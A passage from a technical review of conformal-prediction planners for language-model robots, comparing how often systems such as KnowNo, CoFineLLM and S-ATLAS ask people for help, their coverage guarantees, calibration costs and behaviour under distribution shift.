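| Placing a nut on a peg, simulated | 5.8% | 27% |

Policies can disagree about how to grasp a cup even if every suggested grasp would work. The conformal planner judges movements by their predicted outcomes and requests a takeover only if none of the movements would do what the person wants.

Counting help by step also favours the conformal planner, because a spoken question counts as one step however long the person takes to answer. In a 200-step run, one question would add only half a percentage point to the rate, while KnowNo's measure would count the whole task as one with help. The comparison also didn't hold success rates equal, and the main text doesn't explain how the disagreement cutoff was chosen.

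After retraining on the same number of corrected runs, the robot succeeded in 80% of ambiguous cup tasks with the conformal planner's data and 50% with EnsembleDAgger's, a difference of six tasks in 20. This difference reflects both what the robot learned from the corrections and when it asked for them.

#### When low entropy is a mistake

*Explore until Confident* (2024) tested an entropy rule and a conformal rule, each at different cutoffs, for deciding when a robot should stop exploring rather than when it should ask a person for help. The simulated robot moved through a building to answer a question about it and stopped once it was confident of the answer. The conformal rule did significantly better.

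With the entropy rule, the robot often stopped exploring too early. When it faced something irrelevant, such as an empty wall, the vision-language model gave confident but biased answers, so the entropy was low. A stricter cutoff made the robot explore longer than necessary in other cases. The conformal method also used a score for how relevant each view was to the question, so at least part of its advantage came from better information.

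## Longer tasks in grid worlds and simulated homes

Most of the tasks so far required a single decision, and each food-sorting trial required three. Tidying a kitchen or following directions through a building can require dozens. A conformal planner asks for help more often in these longer tasks because it has more chances to ask and because it needs a lower cutoff, which makes it more likely to ask at each step.

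### How one hard step affects the others

The guarantee covers the whole task, so the task counts as a failure if the planner leaves the right action out of its prediction set at any step. With an 85% target, a planner could leave it out in 15% of one-step tasks but, if misses were independent, in only 1.6% of the steps of a ten-step task.

KnowNo therefore scores each calibration task by its lowest-scoring right action. Suppose that in nine steps of a ten-step task the right action scores 0.95 and the best wrong one 0.03, while in the tenth step the right action scores 0.02. If enough calibration tasks contain a step like the tenth, the cutoff falls to 0.02. The wrong action then passes the cutoff in the nine easy steps too, so the robot asks for help in all ten steps when it needs help only in the tenth.

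*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* lowers the cutoff further. If either a Coke or a Sprite would do and they score 0.6 and 0.2, KnowNo calibrates on the 0.6, but this planner uses the 0.2. It aims to keep every acceptable option in the set so that the robot doesn't guess at an unstated preference.

A planner could instead calibrate on individual steps and ignore which task they came from. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, compared this with calibrating on whole routes, using programs that follow written directions through scans of real buildings. With a program called DUET and a 90% target, calibrating on steps gave sets that averaged 2.6 moves and contained the right move in only 85% of steps. Calibrating on whole routes raised that share to 97%, but the sets grew to an average of 6.7 moves.

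Their method is also meant to produce long lists mainly in steps where the program's confidence is low. It divides each nonconformity score by 2 − p, where p is the confidence of the top option, and keeps an option if the result is at most q̂. With q̂ = 0.6, an option needs a confidence of at least 0.37 when p is 0.95, but only 0.04 when p is 0.4. This helps little when the program gives high confidence to a wrong option, because the cutoff is strictest in those steps.

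### Training a model to leave fewer options

In CoFineLLM, Wang and colleagues tried to shrink the prediction sets by training the language model itself. The missions take place in BabyAI-Text, a simulated six-by-six grid with keys, balls, boxes and doors. A typical instruction is to put the yellow ball next to the red key. The model reads a description of where things are and chooses among six actions, such as turning left or picking up an object.

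These missions are unambiguous, so a perfect planner would never ask for help. Every question comes from the model's own errors or uncertainty, so the help rate doesn't measure how well the planner detects ambiguity. Because all the planners in the study used conformal prediction and differed only in their training, the results can't show whether conformal planners ask less often than planners that use prompting, entropy or uncalibrated cutoffs.

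The model was Gemma3-1B, which before training kept all six actions at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning on 4,000 missions rewards the model for giving the right action a high probability. CoFineLLM adds a penalty:

penalty = max(0, r − t) if the right action scores at least t, and 0 otherwise,

where t is the current cutoff and r is the score of the strongest wrong action. With a cutoff of 0.10, a right action at 0.80 and a wrong one at 0.15, the penalty is 0.05. If the right action is itself below the cutoff, there is no penalty, so the model first learns to be right and then to rule out rivals. The program recalculates the cutoff periodically as the model changes.

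An earlier method that penalises large prediction sets without the ordinary training term failed here. The model was so confidently wrong that small adjustments to it barely changed the penalty, and the model kept asking for help at every step.

The table gives results for 400 test missions, averaged over three runs, and for 80 missions in a different setting. During development, both models used a 95% target in training or calibration. The other targets apply only at test time.

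| Target | Training | Help per step | Missions without a question | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Ordinary | 3.7% | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| 85% | With penalty | 1.0% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| 90% | Ordinary | 7.2% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| 90% | With penalty | 4.4% | 70.3% | 97.6% |
| 95% | Ordinary | 12.7% | 41.2% | 98.7% |
| 95% | With penalty | 9.7% | 49.8% | 98.7% |
| 96% | Ordinary | 14.4% | 37.8% | 98.8% |
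| 96% | With penalty | 13.3% | 38.3% | 99.0% |
| 95%, new setting | Ordinary | 11.7% | 58.9% | 95.1% |
| 95%, new setting | With penalty | 6.0% | 71.7% | 98.1% |

Wang and colleagues report relative changes, such as a 72% drop in help at the 85% target and a 24% drop at the 95% target. In absolute terms, the penalty lowered help per step by a similar amount at the 85%, 90% and 95% targets, between 2.7 and 3.0 percentage points.

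At a 96% target, the penalty raised the share of missions without a question by only half a percentage point, or two missions in 400. With 400 calibration missions, raising the target from 95% to 96% moves the cutoff from about the 20th-lowest mission score to the 16th-lowest, so a few difficult missions can determine the result.

#### Help per step and missions without a question

The robot asked for help in only 9.7% of steps, but it interrupted the person in half of its missions. These rates are consistent if missions take about seven steps and questions occur independently from step to step.

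The new setting shows how much the share of missions without a question depends on mission length. It was a three-by-five grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, and the cutoff still came from the original grids. With ordinary training, help per step barely changed, from 12.7% to 11.7%, but the share of missions without a question rose from 41.2% to 58.9%, presumably because missions in a smaller grid are shorter.

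The penalty raised that share by a further 13 points in the new setting, which is only about ten of 80 missions. Wang and colleagues also ran plans on a TurtleBot in a miniature street as a demonstration, but the figures in the table come from planning tests.

#### More coverage than the user requested

In the original grids, coverage was between 96% and 99% at every target. At the 85% target, coverage was at least 11 points too high, a gap far too large to be chance. One possible cause is that several routes lead to the same object. If calibration counts only one route as right but the test accepts any plan that works, the calibration scores are worse than they should be and the cutoff is set too low.

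With the penalised model, raising the target from 85% to 95% increased coverage by only 1.7 points, but the share of missions with a question rose from 8% to 50%. The 85% setting would have been enough for a user who wanted 95% success, though only a test on labelled missions could have shown that.

Most of those extra questions were unnecessary. At the 85% target, the penalised model finished 92.2% of missions without asking, and at most 3% of all missions failed, so its top choices must have been right throughout at least 89% of missions. At the 95% target, the same model asked in 50% of missions, so in at least 39% of missions it asked when it would have succeeded alone.

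### Teams of robots in simulated homes

Some of the same researchers had earlier applied conformal prediction to teams of robots. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) introduced a planner called S-ATLAS in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* and tested it in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes. In the tests, 1, 3, 10 or 15 robots had to move objects such as apples, bread and kettles to given places, sometimes with a safety rule such as never picking up a knife.

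The robots choose their actions in turn, and each sees what the earlier ones chose. Each robot picks from 28 possible actions and has its own prediction set. If that set holds more than one action, the robots can choose again in a different order before asking a person for help. This produced single-action sets in two of the five scenarios where the researchers tried it. In the main tests, the robot asked a person without trying a different order first.

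The table shows the share of decisions in which a robot asked for help, across 110 scenarios.

| Language model | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 40% |

With GPT-3.5, the teams succeeded in 94.6% of missions at the 90% target and 96.6% at the 95% target. Each test used only 30 calibration missions, so at the 95% target the cutoff is the lowest score that any correct action received in them. A single low score among several hundred decisions therefore sets the cutoff for every robot at every step.

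Wang, He and Kantaros report only the share of decisions on which robots asked for help, but the share of missions completed without a question can be roughly estimated from the mission lengths. A single robot had up to 15 decisions to make, and a team of fifteen had up to 60. If each decision had an independent 4.4% chance of prompting a question, regardless of team size, then at those maximum lengths about half of the single-robot missions would finish without a question, compared with about 7% of the fifteen-robot missions.

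The questions also prevented few failures. In a separate test with GPT-3.5 and no help, the planner succeeded in 88% of the same 110 scenarios overall. Help raised this by about 7 points at the 90% target. If the missions ran to their maximum length, the average mission included about 1.3 questions, or roughly 19 for each extra success. KnowNo needed 2.7 questions per extra success in the kitchen trials, where each task was a single decision and the robot alone was right much less often. When a planner already succeeds most of the time on long tasks, a cutoff low enough to catch its rare mistakes also makes it ask about many steps it would have got right.

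#### One prediction set for the whole team

The only baseline that could ask for help was also conformal. It treated the team as one robot and chose a joint action for everybody. Two robots with 28 actions each have 784 joint actions, and fifteen have about 5 × 10²¹, so the comparison used two robots and 20 scenarios. The last column uses the published rates to estimate how often at least one of the two robots would ask at a given moment, assuming they ask independently.

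| Language model | Target | Team as one robot | S-ATLAS, per decision | S-ATLAS, either robot asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80% | 62% | 16% | 29% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90% | 88% | 29% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 13.4% | 1.4% | 3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | 30% | 8% | 15% |

The published help rates make S-ATLAS's advantage look somewhat larger than it is, because S-ATLAS makes two decisions for every one the baseline makes. Even after allowing for this, it asked for help much less often than the baseline. The researchers observed that larger option sets tend to raise the help rate.

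KnowNo avoids long lists of options by having the model propose four, but this worked badly for teams of robots. With GPT-3.5, the four options included a valid one in 95% of steps for one robot, 48% for three and 20% for ten. Even at 95%, only about 54% of twelve-step missions would have a valid option at every step.

The other baselines were planners that can't ask for help, so the study has no result for prompting or for an uncalibrated cutoff.

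### Finding the way through buildings

Feliren and colleagues also tested when a navigating robot should ask. Their robot asked if its prediction set was larger than a chosen size, and the simulator then supplied the correct move. These are the results for DUET in buildings it had not seen before:

| Robot asks when the set has | Routes completed | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 71.2% | 0% |
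| More than 15 moves | 76.9% | 6.4% |
| More than 8 moves | 91.1% | 32.3% |
| More than 1 move | 98.8% | 68.7% |

Asking more often brings quickly diminishing returns. The first 6.4-point increase in the asking rate raised success by 5.7 points, while the last 36.4-point increase raised it by 7.7. The bottom row is KnowNo's rule. A robot that tolerates larger prediction sets before asking gets most of the benefit with less than half of the questions, but the conformal guarantee no longer covers its success, because the robot may act when the right move is in the set but isn't the top one.

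The researchers tried these sizes on the test routes, so a user would still have to choose one using other data. They didn't compare the rule with a plain confidence or entropy cutoff, which could also raise success by asking more questions.

When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes whose prediction sets contained the right move at every step almost exactly matched the guaranteed target. When calibration used familiar buildings and testing used new ones, that share fell below the target in all but one of the reported combinations of program and dataset.

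*Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025) tested a related but shorter task, in which a robot made a single judgement about what kind of place it was in. Prompting did poorly on this test, which used scans of real building interiors from Matterport3D.

| Method | Success | Help |
|---|---|---|
| No Help | About 12% | 0% |
| Prompt Set | About 19% | 15% |
| Binary | 100% | 100% |

A robot that asked at random in 15% of cases and always got the right answer would have succeeded about 25% of the time, so Prompt Set's lists must often have left out the right place. Binary asked every time, so it saved the person no work. Unlike the two prompts, the conformal method let the user choose a point between these extremes. But because the robot so rarely succeeded without help, any method would have needed a lot of help to become reliable.

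### Uncalibrated cutoffs over many steps

Some recent household planners pass difficult decisions to a larger language model instead of a person. The larger model can fix a poor plan but has no access to what the person left unsaid, so tests of these planners measure how well a cutoff detects mistakes.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps. In 100 trial runs, a small model, Qwen3-80B, took 2,411 steps, and GPT-5.2 labelled 36% of them as mistakes. The entropy of the chosen action ranked a mistaken step above a sound one 71% of the time, compared with 68% for perplexity and 50% for guessing.

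They set each cutoff to produce a chosen number of calls to the larger model, whereas KnowNo sets its cutoff to reach a chosen success rate. In 400 test tasks, the small model succeeded in 68% alone and 81% when a perplexity cutoff triggered calls to GPT-5.2. Calling GPT-5.2 at random moments, with the same intended number of calls, gave 77%. Random calls produced about two thirds of the gain, and the remaining four points are close to the margin of error. Perhaps many mistakes in these tasks, such as searching the same room twice, can be corrected later, so the timing of a call matters less than it would for a robot about to microwave a metal bowl.

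Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, tried to control both the success rate and how often the robot calls for help. Their simulated robot fetches, places, cleans or heats things in four rooms within six steps. Calibration accepts a perplexity cutoff only if tests on whole tasks support a success rate of at least 52% with calls in at most 70% of steps. The two planners with calibrated cutoffs met both limits, while a planner with its cutoff at the median perplexity did not. Both limits are loose, but the planners use similar scores, so the result shows the benefit of calibrating the cutoff.

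The better of the two calibrated planners also stopped the small model's reasoning once its choice had settled. Farzaneh and Simeone suggest that longer reasoning made the model more confident in wrong actions, which hid the steps where it needed help. In Derner's household test, by contrast, a short reasoning step made confidence more reliable, so the amount of reasoning may matter.

The robot also needed more help on longer tasks in Liu and colleagues' robot-arm tests. On their set of long tasks, the robot with the learned estimate needed help in 66% of decisions to reach a 40% success target. On the other three sets, it needed help in 42% to 45% of decisions to reach an 80% target.

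Liu and colleagues added each correction to the demonstrations the robot could look up. Over successive rounds, the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less. But each addition changed its behaviour, so every round required a new cutoff from fresh calibration runs.

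## How far the comparisons can be trusted

The table shows the main comparisons. All figures are percentages. Help is the share of tasks in which the planner asked for help, or the share of steps where the cell is marked "steps". A dash marks a figure that is unknown or doesn't apply.

| Study and tasks | Model | Ambiguous tasks | Target | Planner | Success / help | Baseline | Success / help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
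| Ren and colleagues, food sorting | PaLM-2L | – | 75 | KnowNo | 76 / 58 of steps | Simple Set, tuned | 76 / 72 of steps |
| Ren and colleagues, kitchen | PaLM-2L | 43 to 57 | 85 | KnowNo | 87 / 67 | Simple Set, tuned | 87 / 81 |
| Liang and colleagues, ordinary kitchen | GPT-3.5 | 69 | 85 | KnowNo | 83 / 74.5 | Prompt Set | 77 / 70 |
| Liang and colleagues, ordinary kitchen | GPT-4 | 69 | 85 | KnowNo | 83 / 72 | Prompt Set | 90 / 65.5 |
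| Liang and colleagues, safety kitchen | GPT-3.5 | 61 | 85 | KnowNo | 84.5 / 94 | Prompt Set | 69.5 / 57 |
| Liang and colleagues, safety kitchen | GPT-4 | 61 | 85 | KnowNo | 84.5 / 77.5 | Prompt Set | 82.5 / 63 |
| Ivanova and colleagues, KnowNo's kitchen tasks | GPT-3.5 | 57 | 80 | KnowNo | 79 / 80 or 85 | Binary | – / 99 |
| Lidard and colleagues, two arms | GPT-4 with vision | – | – | KnowNo | 75 / 93 | Entropy Set | 94 / 88 |
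| Mullen and Manocha, kitchen | GPT-4 | 43 to 57 | – | LAP | 70 / 42 | KnowNo's score | 70 / 63 |
| Wang and colleagues, grid missions | Gemma3-1B | 0 | 95 | Trained with penalty | 98.7 / 9.7 of steps | Ordinary training | 98.7 / 12.7 of steps |

The table leaves out the AmbiK results because AmbiK counts key words in the prediction set, not successes. In the last two rows, both planners use the same rule and differ only in their scores or training.

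Comparing figures within a row of the table is safer than comparing them down a column, because no two studies used the same combination of tasks, model and target. KnowNo's help rate ranges from 63% to 94% on the kitchen tasks alone.

### Why the headline reductions don't line up

The same result can look small or large depending on how it is reported. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen experiment, the robot asked for help on 81% of tasks with Simple Set and 67% with KnowNo, a drop of 14 percentage points, or 17%. The share of tasks without a question therefore rose from 19% to 33%, an increase of 74%.

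Ren and colleagues report changes in percentage points, whereas Mullen and Manocha report relative changes, as do Wang and colleagues, so the headline figures aren't all directly comparable.

Only some of the studies compare planners at equal success rates. Ren and colleagues do, as do Mullen and Manocha. Wang and colleagues' two models happened to have equal coverage at the 95% target. Liang and colleagues compared KnowNo with prompts at whatever success rate each prompt reached.

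A comparison can be informative even when the methods' success rates differ. On the ordinary kitchen set with GPT-4, Prompt Set asked less and succeeded more than KnowNo, so adjusting for success could not favour KnowNo. On the safety set with GPT-4, KnowNo succeeded two percentage points more often but asked 14.5 points more often. Prompt Set could have closed that success gap by asking extra questions at random in tasks where it acted alone. If more than one in seven of those questions had prevented a failure, it would still have asked less than KnowNo. Its overstep rate of 36% suggests that about one in three would have.

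### What 50 or 200 tasks can show

For a rate p measured on n independent tasks, a 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

KnowNo's help rate of 77.5% on 200 safety tasks therefore has a margin of about six points either way. A gap between two planners has a wider margin because both rates are uncertain. These intervals are calculations from the published rates:

| Gap | Size in points | 95% interval |
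|---|---|---|
| Help, KnowNo minus Prompt Set, safety set, GPT-4 | 14.5 | 6 to 23 |
| Over-asking, same planners and tasks | 47 | 36 to 59 |
| Over-asking, same planners, ordinary set, GPT-4 | 37 | 22 to 51 |
| Help per step, Simple Set minus KnowNo, food sorting | 14 | 3 to 25 |
| Missions without a question, penalty minus ordinary training, 95% target | 8.6 | 2 to 15 |
| The same gap in the new grid setting | 12.8 | −2 to 27 |

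The food-sorting interval is likely too narrow, because it treats the 150 steps as independent and steps in the same trial probably aren't. The intervals for Liang and colleagues' planners may be too wide, because both planners faced the same tasks and a task-by-task comparison would usually be more precise.

Other differences are too small to be conclusive. In food sorting, KnowNo asked for help at least once in 46 of 50 trials, and Simple Set did so in all 50. If the two planners were equally likely to ask, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.12 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts.

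Even the success rates are matched only approximately. A rate of 76% over 50 trials has a margin of error of 12 points, so two planners that both scored 76% could have considerably different long-run rates. The kitchen percentages can't come from 50 trials, which would give only even percentages. If each planner had 100 trials, the 14-point difference in how often they asked for help would have a confidence interval of 2 to 26 points.

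These intervals also leave out the variation between calibration sets. With 400 calibration tasks and a target of 85%, true coverage typically varies by three or four percentage points either way. In the spatial and numeric tabletop tests, each extra point of success requires about two more points of help. A new calibration set could therefore move the help rate by six or seven points, as much as the sampling error from 200 test tasks. Researchers could estimate this variation with little extra work by pooling their labelled tasks, splitting them at random many times and recalculating the cutoff from the saved scores.

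Despite these limitations, the most reliable finding is that KnowNo over-asks more than Prompt Set. It did so with both models on both of Liang and colleagues' mixed kitchen sets, by 27 to 68 points. The four comparisons aren't fully independent, since the two models faced the same tasks, but chance is unlikely to explain the pattern.

### A weak group behind a good average

KnowNo's guarantee covers the average over all tasks, so one kind of task can make up for another. Take a test with 63 clear tasks and 137 ambiguous ones, as in the ordinary kitchen set. If coverage is 98% on the clear tasks and 79% on the ambiguous ones, the average is

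(63 × 0.98 + 137 × 0.79) / 200 = 0.85.

The planner meets its target, but it fails in about one clear task and 29 ambiguous ones. For someone who often gives vague instructions, the robot is much less reliable than its target.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (2024) warns that the guarantee could create "a false sense of security", because coverage may not hold in specific subpopulations. It recommends checking coverage separately for sensitive inputs.

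Liang and colleagues tested clear and ambiguous tasks separately, and their results suggest a milder imbalance for KnowNo than in the example. The gap was 1.5 points with GPT-4 and six points with GPT-3.5, though the six-point gap is about as large as its margin of error. These tests were apparently easier than the ordinary mix of tasks, so they don't show how coverage was divided in that mix.

A planner can instead calibrate by group, calculating a cutoff for each group of calibration tasks and applying the matching cutoff to each new task. The robot must be able to recognise a task's group before it acts. Tasks could therefore be grouped by room, user or whether an appliance is involved, but not by ambiguity, because a robot that could recognise ambiguity could already decide when to ask.

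Calibrating on smaller groups of tasks means the planner has to ask for help more often to give the same guarantee. If 400 kitchen tasks divide evenly among seven types, each type has about 57. To be 99% sure of at least 85% coverage, a planner with 57 calibration tasks has to aim for about 95%, compared with 89% for one that pools all 400. If each extra success takes two extra questions, that six-point difference would add about 12 points to the help rate.

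Even without this insurance, equal coverage requires more questions. In the example, raising coverage on the ambiguous tasks from 79% to 85% means about eight more successes. If each new question replaces a guess between two equally likely options, the robot must ask about 16 more questions, which raises its help rate over the 200 tasks by eight percentage points. Letting coverage on the clear tasks fall to 85% would restore the old average but might save few questions, and hardly anyone would want a robot to fail at clear instructions just to equalize coverage.

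An average success rate is a reasonable goal if every failure is equally bad. It fits poorly when the robot could fail by bringing the wrong soda or by putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

### A helper who never errs and never minds

The success rates in the kitchen and tabletop tests depend on the person always answering correctly, and Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work.

If people answered wrongly 5% of the time, KnowNo's success rate in the original kitchen tasks would fall from 87% to about 84%, just below the target. KnowNo acted alone in 33% of the tasks, so between 54% and 67% of all tasks succeeded after a question, and 5% of those is about three points. Simple Set asked more often and would lose up to four points, so human error makes a low help rate more valuable.

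A planner could allow for such errors in its calibration. If h is the highest chance of a wrong answer in any task where the robot asks, then

failure rate ≤ ε + h.

If people answer wrongly 5% of the time (h = 5%), the planner needs 90% coverage to keep 85% success, which raises the minimum help rate in the numeric tabletop test from 70% to 80%. Some targets, such as 99% success, become impossible, because even a robot that asked for help in every task would fail in 5% of them.

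Real people might also do better than the simulated one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a person may have information that the model lacks. A real person would also probably say what they wanted when it wasn't on KnowNo's list, instead of halting the robot. On the safety set with GPT-3.5, KnowNo asked for help in 94% of tasks and succeeded in 84.5%. If people could answer in their own words and were always correct, it would have succeeded in at least 94%. It could then have met an 85% target with fewer questions.

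There is little evidence about how people respond. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* says researchers lack a deep understanding of how people use prediction sets, and that the field puts coverage ahead of other things people may care about, such as the losses from bad decisions.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) includes a study with real users and a real robot arm, but the robot was asking for demonstrations. It asked with no explanation, after showing its current behaviour, or after describing in words what it was unsure about. A similar experiment could test whether people answer a KnowNo shortlist more accurately than an open question.

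Labels can also vary from person to person. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch a robot's movements and flag unsafe ones. Their warning system has a guaranteed miss rate, but only as measured against that person's judgements. A household planner's guarantee is similarly limited to the preferences of whoever labelled the calibration tasks.

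KnowNo asked about 2.7 questions for each extra success in the kitchen, which is worthwhile only if a failure is at least 2.7 times as bad as an interruption. Readers can't judge this from the help rate alone, because answering "top or middle drawer?" takes less effort than choosing among five options while cooking.

Calibration also takes people's time. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting its calibration tasks from the person it will serve, who would state their true intentions. Labelling 400 multi-step tasks took about four hours. If KnowNo asks 14 fewer questions per 100 tasks, the robot must do about 2,900 tasks before it has avoided as many questions as the person answered during calibration. A manufacturer could label the tasks once for all its customers, but then the calibration tasks would no longer come from the home where the robot works.

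### Test tasks from the same templates

Ren and colleagues drew their calibration and test tasks from the same templates, so a success rate near 85% shows that the planner works as designed but is little evidence of how well it would work in a new home.

The help rates are more informative because calibration doesn't fix them in advance. A comparison of two planners on the same tasks also remains valid for those tasks.

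*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists language-based planning among the uses of conformal prediction that assume exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information. Data from a working robot is more like a time series, whose distribution can change.

#### What happened when the tasks changed

KnowNo's target success rate was 85%. On Liang and colleagues' 100 tasks with new objects and instructions, it succeeded 80% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4. The margins of error are eight and seven points, respectively, so the results are consistent with either no loss of coverage or a loss of several points.

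Wang and colleagues' planners stayed above their 95% target in a new grid setting, but they started well above it. With ordinary training, coverage fell from 98.7% to 95.1%, which is still only about four failures in 80 missions. The same drop would have put a planner that started at exactly 95% below the target. In Feliren and colleagues' navigation tests, coverage usually fell below the target in new buildings.

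The language model can change too. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested cutoffs calibrated under different settings from those in use. One test used compressed Qwen2.5 models, the MobileActions dataset and a 70% coverage target. For the smallest model, mismatched cutoffs put coverage 11 points above the target on average but 10 points below it in the worst case. For the two larger models, the worst case was within a point of the target. A robot whose supplier updates or compresses its model may therefore need recalibration even if nothing in the home has changed.

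Even with the matched cutoffs, a planner like KnowNo can ask needless questions when the target is well below the model's own accuracy. KnowNo asks whenever its prediction set is empty, and the smallest model's sets held 0.72 options on average, so at least 28% of them were empty.

#### Guarantees that allow for change

*C-GRPO* (2026) shows that coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If 10% of the instructions in a new home are of a kind absent from calibration and the rest are the same as before, the distance is at most 0.10, so expected coverage of 85% can't fall below 75%. In tests on language tasks, the coverage of a model calibrated on school mathematics stayed well above its theoretical minimum even on very different science questions.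 But it is hard to measure the distance between a set of calibration templates and the instructions given in a home the robot hasn't entered.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) uses robust conformal prediction, which maintains coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance of the original. This protection also means asking for help more often. To guarantee 85% coverage after a shift of up to 0.10 in total variation, a planner has to calibrate for 95% coverage. In the numeric tabletop test, that raises the minimum help rate from 70% to 90%.

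#### A home with fewer ambiguous instructions

A shift can also change how often the robot asks without lowering its coverage. The kitchen sets probably contain far more ambiguity than ordinary life. Ivanova and colleagues cite research in which clarifications made up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of interactions in which one person follows another's instructions.

Suppose that 11% of instructions in a home were ambiguous, and that each planner asked about clear and ambiguous instructions at the same rates as on the ordinary kitchen set with GPT-4.

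| Planner | Help rate | Share of questions that are needless |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 52% | 82% |
| Prompt Set | 20% | 50% |

On the original tasks, the planners' help rates were 6.5 points apart. Here the gap is 32 points, because over-asking widens it more when most instructions are clear. Recalibrating KnowNo on tasks from the home would probably raise its cutoff and remove many needless questions, though it might miss more of the ambiguous instructions.
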